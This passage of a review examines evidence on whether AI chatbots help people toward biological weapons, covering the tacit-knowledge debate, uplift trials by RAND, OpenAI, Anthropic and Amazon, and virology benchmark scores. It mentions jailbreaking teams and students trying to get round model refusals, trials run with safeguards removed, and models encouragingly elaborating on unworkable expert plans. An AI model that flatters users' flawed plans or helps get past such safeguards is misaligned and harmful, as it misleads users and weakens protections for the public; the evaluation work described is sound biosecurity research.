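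Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge this idea most directly in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper. They argue that safety assessments underestimate the risk from AI because they wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, which they define strictly as know-how that no one can put into words. They break the supposed barrier into abilities they call "elements of success", such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that because a person can describe each one in words, a language model can too.

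Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who made a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned how to make it from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes describe how he chose between methods and dealt with repeated problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry considerably more complex than the laboratory techniques used to work with animal viruses.

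Breivik learned difficult practical work without a teacher, but we can't infer from his case how often people as determined as he was succeed, since those who give up seldom leave a record. The comparison with biology is also open to dispute, because complexity is only one measure of difficulty. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours.

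Breivik had the internet but no chatbot, so his success is at most evidence that the skill barrier is low for people who use only search. A chatbot might have saved him time, or helped someone less persistent to finish, but his case doesn't show either.

Brent and McKelvey also asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The dialogues support the narrower claim that models can describe this work but, like the earlier demonstrations, they do not measure uplift.

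Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers arguments of this kind in the Georgetown article, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She objects that analysts make the problem look solvable by defining tacit knowledge narrowly, as tips that someone could write down. She agrees that some tacit knowledge is like that, but argues that people also do things essential to an experiment without realizing it. They can't write these habits down, and they pass them on only by working side by side with others for long periods.

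She also argues that no protocol is universal. A written procedure reflects the water, equipment, supplies and staff of the laboratory where it was developed, so anyone using it elsewhere has to adjust it. In the interview, she describes a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a technique that looked simple and is taught in schools. He could do it by the end of the year, but it stopped working when he went home. The scientists suspected a difference in the water but weren't sure.

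A chatbot can help with part of this problem because, unlike a printed protocol, it can ask what equipment the user has and adjust its instructions. But the Belgian researcher, a trained scientist, could not have told it which condition had changed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects novices to do worse, because they can't tell good advice from bad and because even perfect advice doesn't give them the skill to carry it out. She accepts that AI may help experts find and fix problems. On this point she is close to Brent and McKelvey, on the other side of the debate, who complain that tests overlook the help AI gives to skilled people.

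Their remaining disagreement is empirical. If a project requires only the separate abilities that Brent and McKelvey list, novices with accurate written guidance should usually succeed in the lab. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, many will fail even when they follow correct instructions. Neither conversations with a model nor the history of programmes that ended before the models existed can settle this.

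The barrier may also change as people find ways to record more of what scientists do. A start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, films scientists with head-mounted and overhead cameras and trains AI models to recognise their tools and movements, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Recording a movement is still far from teaching someone to make it, however. In an article on engineering biology, Lalitha Sundaram of the University of Cambridge suggests that interactive teaching, standard parts and automation could all weaken the barrier.

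### How much skill an attacker needs

People in this dispute often treat tacit knowledge as a single barrier. In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, proposed dividing it by how long each skill takes to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, arranges laboratory skills on a scale from routine execution to expert judgement.

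| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order, on time and without missing a step | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a protocol to the equipment, scale, organism or local conditions | Months to years |
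| Diagnosing new failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for novices, who would normally need years of practice and a mentor to learn them. But they claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If so, much of the expertise that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes is unnecessary for some attacks.

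The scale fits part of her evidence well. Stepnogorsk took three years to adapt a process to a new site, which falls within "months to years". The Belgian researcher's case fits less well, because he took about a year to learn what looked like a manual technique, for which the scale allows weeks. Jia and colleagues could reply that few techniques are so delicate. She and they disagree mainly about which rows of the table an attacker needs, and much less about how long each row takes.

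Jia and colleagues cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 as evidence that basic skills are within reach. About 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biology, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that many people can learn basic laboratory work. They are weaker evidence of how quickly someone could learn it alone, because a degree takes years and students usually have teachers. Training courses slightly support the short times at the top of the scale. Advance's *Practical Laboratory Skills*, a course at Harwell in England, covers pipetting and other basics in one day, though a day of teaching does not make someone competent.

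The learning times are the SecureBio scientists' estimates, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. That experience is valuable, but the former weapons scientists who at first called the work easy were also very experienced. The claim about the simplest route is also a judgement. Counts of students and degrees help show how many people have basic skills, but not whether those skills are enough to cause harm. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they are enough, because publishing a description of the route would be dangerous.

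Even if the claim is correct, chatbots may not add much to what a search engine provides. Jia and colleagues say training resources for many of the relevant skills are already widely available, and someone with internet access but no chatbot can find them too. They leave the effect of AI to a later article. A low skill barrier would make misuse more likely with or without a chatbot. It would also weaken the argument that better information is useless to a novice, since the novice could plausibly learn the skills needed to use it.

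Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which few novices completed the main tasks, is a partial check on these estimates. However, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so missing know-how was not the only obstacle.

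## Experiments on written plans and protocols

Experiments that ask people to write a plan test whether a chatbot gives them better information than a search engine does, without also testing their laboratory skills. Researchers usually assign participants at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot, and experts grade what each person or team writes. Nobody has to handle a dangerous organism, but the plans go untested, so the results depend on the experts' judgement.

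### The first two controlled studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND study that used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two LLMs, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

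Four experts scored the biology of each plan and four scored its operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which a low score on either part reduces more than it would an ordinary average. One team with LLM A scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37 instead of the ordinary average of 2.88.

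Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of −0.22. If the LLMs had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published test statistic runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could not rule out that LLMs raised scores by most of a point. No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

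The chat logs help explain the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more freely, but in small pieces that its users had to check. Its teams scored 0.56 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.25). One LLM B team said it had got the information it needed from the model, but its plan scored lowest of the twelve.

Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with an LLM. Two had little experience of either biology or LLMs, and their scores of 2.12 and 1.25 were among the three lowest in the study. The third consisted of people skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It scored 5.24, the highest of all, but its plan did not go through the expert discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers credit its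 biology score to careful reading of scientific papers, not to the LLM. They concluded that scores varied more with who was on a team than with whether it had an LLM.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 individuals: 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so the answers did not together form a usable plan.

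An outside biosecurity expert scored the answers for accuracy and completeness on a ten-point scale without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. Accuracy meant including every key step. Completeness meant including the unstated details needed to carry out those steps. OpenAI calls these details "tacit information", and they are weak tacit knowledge in the terms of the previous section.

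With GPT-4, the experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness. The students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. GPT-4 did not save time either, and a task took about 20 to 30 minutes on average.

The larger gain among experts doesn't show that experts benefit more from a chatbot, because OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get round the safeguards. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

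The gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down. LLMs produce long, detailed answers, whereas someone using a search engine may find the same details and not record them. OpenAI raises this possibility itself, and it applies to any study that grades documents.

### The correction for multiple comparisons

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, across five tasks and two groups, which makes up to 50 comparisons. The usual threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.05. If GPT-4 had no effect and the 50 comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at that threshold would be about 92%. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 for 50 comparisons.

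In a footnote, OpenAI says that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected to the correction. Without it, OpenAI's main finding could have been that GPT-4 gave people a measurable advantage.

The Bonferroni correction made a small study much less sensitive. By a rough calculation, a study with 25 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.7 standard deviations at the 0.05 threshold. To have the same chance at 0.001, the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The correction is also too strict when measures rise and fall together, as accuracy and completeness probably do. OpenAI accepts the most practical objection, that missing a real danger may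 do far more harm than a false alarm.

However, 50 uncorrected comparisons will probably produce something that seems significant. Testing total accuracy alone avoids this problem only if the researchers chose it as their main measure before seeing the results, and OpenAI doesn't say that they did. The study is best read as weak evidence of a small gain, not as evidence that GPT-4 made no difference.

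Statistical significance would not have shown whether a difference of 0.88 points matters. OpenAI tried to assess this by counting scores of 8 or more, which it treated as a level of concern. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The company said nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

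### Anthropic's planning trial

In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with a trial of this kind. Much of the later evidence therefore comes from Anthropic testing its own products. It published the main results in the system card, the report released with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

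| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1.00 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic does not define the ± figures, so it is unclear how firm the result is. If they are standard deviations, which describe the spread between individuals, the 38-point gap between Opus 4 and the control group is far too large to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in each average, the gap is only about twice its own standard error, making it borderline statistically significant.

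A score of 63% means that the plans earned 63% of the available marks on average, not that 63% of them would have worked. According to Anthropic, every participant's plan contained critical failures, with or without Claude. The Opus 4 group's plans scored 2.53 times as high as the control group's, but this doesn't show that they were 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that people with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

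Even perfect plans could not have raised the ratio above 4, because the control group scored 25%. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more would indicate significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. The ratio also depends on the control group's score, and eight to ten people give an imprecise estimate of it.

### Trials with experts

In later trials, Anthropic had experts write virology protocols instead of having people without specialist training write attack plans. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a virology trial among its tests for ASL-4, a capability level that Anthropic had earlier defined as being able to substantially help state weapons programmes. On a task about reconstructing a virus, PhD-level participants with Opus 4.5 reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet.

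Anthropic repeated this kind of test in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with the model reportedly averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The first average is 1.73 times the second, and the difference was reportedly significant. The reported total of 33 PhD-level participants may include people from a second trial, in which biologists planned a catastrophic attack. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, lists scores of this type under the virology trial.

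The smaller ratio for Mythos Preview, compared with 2.53 for Opus 4, isn't evidence that the newer model helps less. The experts' control group scored 0.37, so even a perfect score with the model would have given a ratio of only 2.7. The two experiments also used different tasks and participants.

Critical failures have fallen across models, but not steadily. *Section 2* reports that participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No one in the Mythos group produced a complete protocol. In the attack-planning trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

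Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) adds that Mythos and Opus helped PhD-level experts work much faster, which GPT-4 had not done in 2024. But when an expert proposed something unworkable, the model often elaborated on it encouragingly instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator said Mythos had recommended steps that "would actually guarantee failure". Experts are the best placed to catch such advice, yet all of their protocols still contained critical errors.

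Britain's AI Security Institute has also studied protocols, including ones written by novices. In December 2025 it reported that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. Like the demonstrations described earlier, that finding does not measure how much more the models help than a search engine does.

### Two studies that found no clear gain in biology

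Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked instead whether a chatbot could help experts recognise a danger that was not yet public. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The danger was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which a forthcoming report argued could be catastrophic if anyone created and released them. Before the report came out, Esvelt gave twelve people with graduate training in biology one hour to predict the effects of a release.

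Ten people who could use both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web averaged 28.5 out of 100, while two who had only the web averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, which was almost inevitable with only two people in the control group. Copies of Claude graded the answers using a rubric drawn from the report, which is a weaker check than expert grading.

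The errors are more informative than the averages. Most participants accepted Claude's frequent claim that the bacteria could not grow. Esvelt, who helped write the report, questioned the same model while trying not to give away the answer. He kept asking for examples and reappraisals, and the resulting summary scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 under similar questioning. Esvelt admits that he may have unintentionally steered the model. Even so, the gap between 28.5 and 80 suggests that what people got from Claude depended greatly on whether they knew when to doubt it.

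*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger study, which Amazon carried out on one of its models before release. In it, 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the biology part had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings from specialists in the science and in the operational side of attacks, who did not know whether the plan's author had used the model.

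Gupta and colleagues tested separately whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one. In biology, they compared the plans of 49 people who had the model from the start with those of 90 people who had only the internet. Half of those 90 then returned for a second session and revised their plans with the model. They counted a gain as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, equalled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both the writing and the revising comparisons.

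By that test, the model gave no material uplift in biology, but it did in the radiological part, mainly for people writing plans from scratch. Amazon retrained the model and tested it again before release. The biology result comes from many more people than Anthropic's trials, but the standard for uplift was also much stricter. A chatbot that greatly helped people start a plan but did nothing for those revising one would not meet it. OpenAI's gain of 0.88 on a ten-point scale would probably have fallen just short on the size requirement alone.

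The comparison for revisions also has the weakness that everyone who came back for the four-hour second session had the model, and no group spent those four hours with a search engine instead. An improvement could be due to the extra time, and a lack of improvement to tiredness or boredom. The comparison between the 49 and the 90 is more useful for judging chatbots against search engines.

### Why later trials found larger gains

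Anthropic describes its research design as similar to RAND's and attributes their different results to improvements in models between late 2023 and mid-2025. Better models are probably part of the explanation, but the studies also had different safeguards, participants, tasks and scoring.

| Study | Participants | Chatbot and safeguards | Task | Result with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, plus 3 extra teams | Two 2023 models; one often refused | Attack plan, up to 80 hours each | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant |
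| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4; without refusals for experts, standard for students | Five research tasks, up to 5 hours | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for experts, 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Esvelt | 12 trained biologists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prediction, 1 hour | 15 points lower out of 100, not significant |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Groups of 8–10 | Safeguards removed | Acquisition plan, up to 2 days | 2.53 times the control score |
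| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Virology task | Reportedly 1.97 times the control score |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | PhD-level experts | Claude Mythos Preview | Virology protocol | Reportedly 0.64 against 0.37 |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | 139 people with some coursework | Amazon model before release | Attack plan, 6 hours, some with 4 more to revise | No material uplift |

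The best evidence that better models matter comes from Anthropic's acquisition-planning task, which was repeated with three models. The ratio was 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (after Deloitte updated its rubric), 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The difference between 1.53 and 1.70 is too small to mean much with groups of this size. Opus 4's lead is clearer, and the model is the most likely reason it beat Sonnet 4, because both were tested in the same round, with the same rubric and with safeguards removed.

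Safeguards almost certainly reduced the uplift measured in some early experiments. Users of RAND's LLM A repeatedly said they could not get answers from it, and OpenAI's students met refusals that the experts rarely saw. But refusals cannot explain everything, and removing them can't help much if the model doesn't know the answer. RAND's LLM B was more forthcoming than LLM A, yet the teams using it did worse. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 trial in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 participants, using versions with and without safeguards, and found no significant uplift.

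The tasks changed between trials, so any trend across the whole table is unreliable. RAND's teams had long enough to read the scientific literature, and the team that read it most carefully did best. Anthropic's participants had two days at most, so a chatbot could have improved their plans just by saving them time. If the control group would have caught up with another week of searching, part of the 2.53 figure reflects time saved. None of these trials gave both groups several deadlines, which would separate the chatbot's effect on speed from its effect on quality.

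The results are also hard to compare because the studies use different scales. RAND's result equals a ratio of 0.94, but its scale gives even a wholly unworkable plan 1 out of 9, which brings every ratio closer to 1. On a percentage scale where poor plans can score close to zero, the same difference in quality gives a much larger ratio. Comparing "no significant difference" in 2024 with "2.5 times" in 2025 also means comparing a significance test with an effect size, as well as an old model with a new one.

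Amazon's study is the main reason not to treat the rise as universal, because it was recent and large. Its model may have been weaker in biology than Claude Opus 4, or its test may have screened out a real but uneven gain. Together, the trials support the claim that some models from 2025 onwards, with safeguards removed or reduced, help people write noticeably better biological plans than they would with the internet alone. The size of that help is uncertain and differs between models.

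### What a graded plan leaves out

Anthropic says text-based trials leave out hands-on know-how, access to materials, and the persistence of the person carrying out the plan. Many of the plans describe how to obtain materials. An expert can judge whether that description is sensible, but not whether a particular supplier would fill the order or whether the plan's author would give up after three failed attempts.

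An average mark can also hide a fatal error. If a five-step plan earns 90% on four steps and zero on the fifth, because of a mistake that would stop the project, it still averages 72%, yet it cannot work until someone finds the mistake. The studies handle this differently. OpenAI gave no credit for advanced steps in a section if the plan had missed a preliminary one. Gupta and colleagues told their graders to judge each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and asked separately about the plan as a whole. Anthropic counted critical failures in addition to scoring the plans.

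The plans in these trials were first drafts, written to a deadline and without experimental results to learn from, whereas a real attacker could keep revising. The number of critical failures therefore probably overstates the obstacles for a patient expert, but less so for a novice, who would struggle to find the errors.

Grades for the whole plan are forecasts, and forecasters with different training disagree. In the biology part of Amazon's study, scientific specialists gave plans written with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the agent as intended, while operational specialists gave the same plans 25%. Gupta and colleagues reasonably used the lower figure, because a plan has to work both scientifically and operationally, but the gap is larger than many of the effects these trials set out to measure.

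Researchers can't check such forecasts by carrying out the plans. Doing so would be dangerous, and developing parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, according to Hindustan Times. Researchers could instead have people write protocols for a harmless organism, grade the protocols the same way, and then carry them out in a laboratory to see how well a high grade predicts success.

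## Tests of biology knowledge with and without a chatbot

Researchers can grade a test against an answer key, whereas experts who grade a plan have to predict whether it would work. Researchers can also give the same questions to virologists, novices and each new model. But a test covers only what can be put into a question.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether a model can give the kind of help a researcher would normally seek from an experienced colleague. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Images are included in 221 of the questions.

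According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and dropped any they could answer. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology it considered too hazardous.

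In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements. A correct answer selects every true statement and no false ones, and there is no partial credit. A blind guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being correct with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten.

For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to the methods they said they knew best. The virologists had not written or reviewed those questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%.

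That score doesn't mean that virologists misdiagnose four out of five problems in their own laboratories, because one wrong choice among ten statements loses the whole mark, and at work they could ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. SecureBio also notes that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. Individual experts often disagreed with that consensus, while models reproduced it well, presumably because they had learned from the writing of many specialists. On a few questions, models consistently disagreed with the key, and SecureBio acknowledges that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard.

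SecureBio wanted the test to cover tacit knowledge. Virologists often have to interpret an ambiguous result by eye and choose the next step using advice they hear in lab meetings and corridors. SecureBio thinks models have learned much of this knowledge from remarks scattered across papers, forums and patents. If so, the test mostly measures weak tacit knowledge rather than physical skill.

An expert has also already noticed the problem in each question and described the details that matter, so whoever answers it doesn't have to. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a novice get far enough to run into these problems. The test covers the problems that virologists expect people to fail to solve without experienced help.

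### Model scores since 2024

Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of the virologists tested on the questions matched to their expertise. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat every expert who took the test, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 became the second in April 2026, according to SecureBio.

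| Who answered | Average VCT score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own fields | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% |
| o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release (April 2026) | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |

The last figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Models whose weights are public have reached similar levels on a revised 279-question version of the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 such models on the 107 questions without images. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts averaged 21.1% on the same questions.

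GLM-5.2's 56.4% doesn't show that it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two were tested on different questions. Developers' own figures are even harder to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked companies' reports against the STREAM reporting standard and found that developers had reported variations of the VCT differently. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one evaluation.

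Models still have room to improve on the VCT. Most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk quickly became saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* named the VCT as an exception.

None of these scores shows how much a novice gains from having the model as well as a search engine.

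### Novices on eight sets of tasks

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio to measure that gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and at least five of the eight came from SecureBio.

The ten people who alternated between chatbots and the internet alone had no science background and answered written questions from six sets over two months. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks in the other two sets. Each of these 47 worked in one randomly assigned condition and usually did a single task.

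The chatbot group could use ordinary web search and models from several companies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. About a third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The internet-only group searched without AI summaries. Every 30 minutes, everyone submitted a best guess and their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

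Zhang and colleagues' main result was that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with chatbots, but in the body of the paper they label the interval around that figure as an odds ratio interval. Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so when a treatment helps, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio between the success rates. The paper reports adjusted accuracy of about 5% without chatbots and just over 17% with them, a gain of about 12 percentage points. The odds ratio between 5% and 17% is about 3.9, while the ratio of the percentages is 3.4. The 4.16 is therefore probably an odds ratio, and people with chatbots were closer to three and a half times as accurate.

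The gain varied widely between sets. A dash in the table means that the paper's text gives no figure.

| Task set | Internet only | With chatbots | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
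| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, DNA design task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The eighth set, World Class Biology, tests rare specialist knowledge. Novices with chatbots did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four with expert scores, the exception being routine molecular biology. But the experts had at most half an hour for each question, while the novices had an hour and a half on the three tests in the table that have expert scores. The comparison therefore shows that novices with a chatbot can outscore experts who have less time.

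The time allowed for searching also matters for the claim that chatbots only speed up a search. Scores with chatbots rose over the session on most sets, while internet-only scores barely changed. Another half hour of searching would therefore probably not have closed the gap, though several weeks might have. The internet-only participants also had little reason to persist, because most of those answering the written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers.

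Chatbots didn't help on Long-Form Virology, a design exercise in several stages and the only set that allowed 13 hours. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that the task depended on, and they suggest that this left participants to read the right literature rather than search for it. If they are right, much of the chatbots' advantage on the other sets came from finding and selecting information, and a chatbot added little once people had the key source. The evidence for this is thin, because only about 15 people did the task, all with technical backgrounds, and their instructions accidentally left out a section that the grading criteria covered.

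One participant in the internet-only group wrote that the available resources were far too complex to understand, and that an LLM could have simplified the terms. Participants with chatbots most often chose explaining concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful form of help, matching two of the advantages Sandbrink predicted in 2023. But one participant felt they had been finding answers more than learning the underlying principles, which could matter to someone who later had to work without a question sheet.

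### Why models alone often did better

On several question sets, a model working alone scored higher than people who could use it. The gap was widest in molecular biology, where the model scored 49.2% and the people scored 25.3%. A person could have nearly doubled their score there by pasting each question into the right model and copying its answer.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as poor elicitation, meaning that users did not get the best help the models could give. Users can go wrong by leaving out part of the question, choosing a weaker model or overruling a correct answer. About half of the participants with chatbots expressed doubt about which model to believe. One had to search elsewhere after Claude and Gemini disagreed about an option in a virology question. Another found that the models tended to pick the best answers instead of all the correct ones, which is a problem when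 a single omission loses the mark. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

On this reading, the study underestimates how much chatbots could help. Users may become more skilled, or companies may make products that need less skill, and either change would raise users' scores even if the underlying models didn't improve. This reading also implies that a model's own test score is a poor guide to how much it helps novices today.

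Part of the gap may arise because some of the figures for models alone are for whichever model did best, which a participant could not have known in advance. Deferring to the model also helps in a test because someone has already written a complete question, whereas in a laboratory the user has to supply it.

Trusting a chatbot completely would still be risky, because the best models miss nearly half of the VCT questions. Esvelt's participants lost marks by accepting a wrong claim from Claude. Novices need to be able to tell which answers to trust, and the chatbots improved this ability only slightly. When people with chatbots said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group.

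The models alone did not outscore people with chatbots on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, people with chatbots scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, some participants had found the questions online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that set early. On the human pathogen test, people with chatbots and the average model scored almost the same.

### What the safeguards figure measures

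Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure is indirect evidence because it comes from free-text notes that participants wrote after each task, which an LLM searched for complaints about refusals or safety filters. The suggested topics for the notes included moments when a chatbot had been unhelpful or frustrating but did not mention safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and moved on might not have recorded it.

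The coding of the notes also looks rough. It marked "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of people with chatbots and 22.1% of people without them, even though the second group had no chatbot that could refuse. The published percentages are only possible with a total of at least 77, but the study had 57 participants, so the analysis must have counted some people more than once.

Refusals also depend heavily on the product. When SecureBio later gave the human pathogen questions directly to models, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of them. The pre-release GPT-5.5, tested with its external content filters switched off, refused 0.1%. Only 11% of participants in the novice study used Opus 4, which was released halfway through the study.

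The finding shows that safeguards did not stop novices from making large gains on these questions. It is weaker evidence about how safeguards handle requests for help with an attack, because most tasks were troubleshooting questions that a legitimate researcher might ask.

### From a higher score to greater danger

Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be substantially lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, which they describe as specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise better than the claim about tacit knowledge, and there are reasons to think the gain is smaller than reported.

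The written results come from only ten people, who gave roughly 390 answers between them. This tells us less about novices in general than a similar number of answers from several hundred people would. The ten participants were novices by their own account. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, but two had studied computing, and one wrote of relying on "past wet lab work" to answer a question. Some had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than most novices at using them.

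The choice of questions matters more for the comparison with a search engine. SecureBio had removed every VCT question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so the internet-only group was bound to do badly, and its score of 5.1% partly reflects that choice. Chatbots clearly helped with the remaining questions, which may well be the ones on which a real project would stall. But the result can't show how often someone would meet a problem that a search engine can't solve, and a chatbot's overall benefit depends on that.

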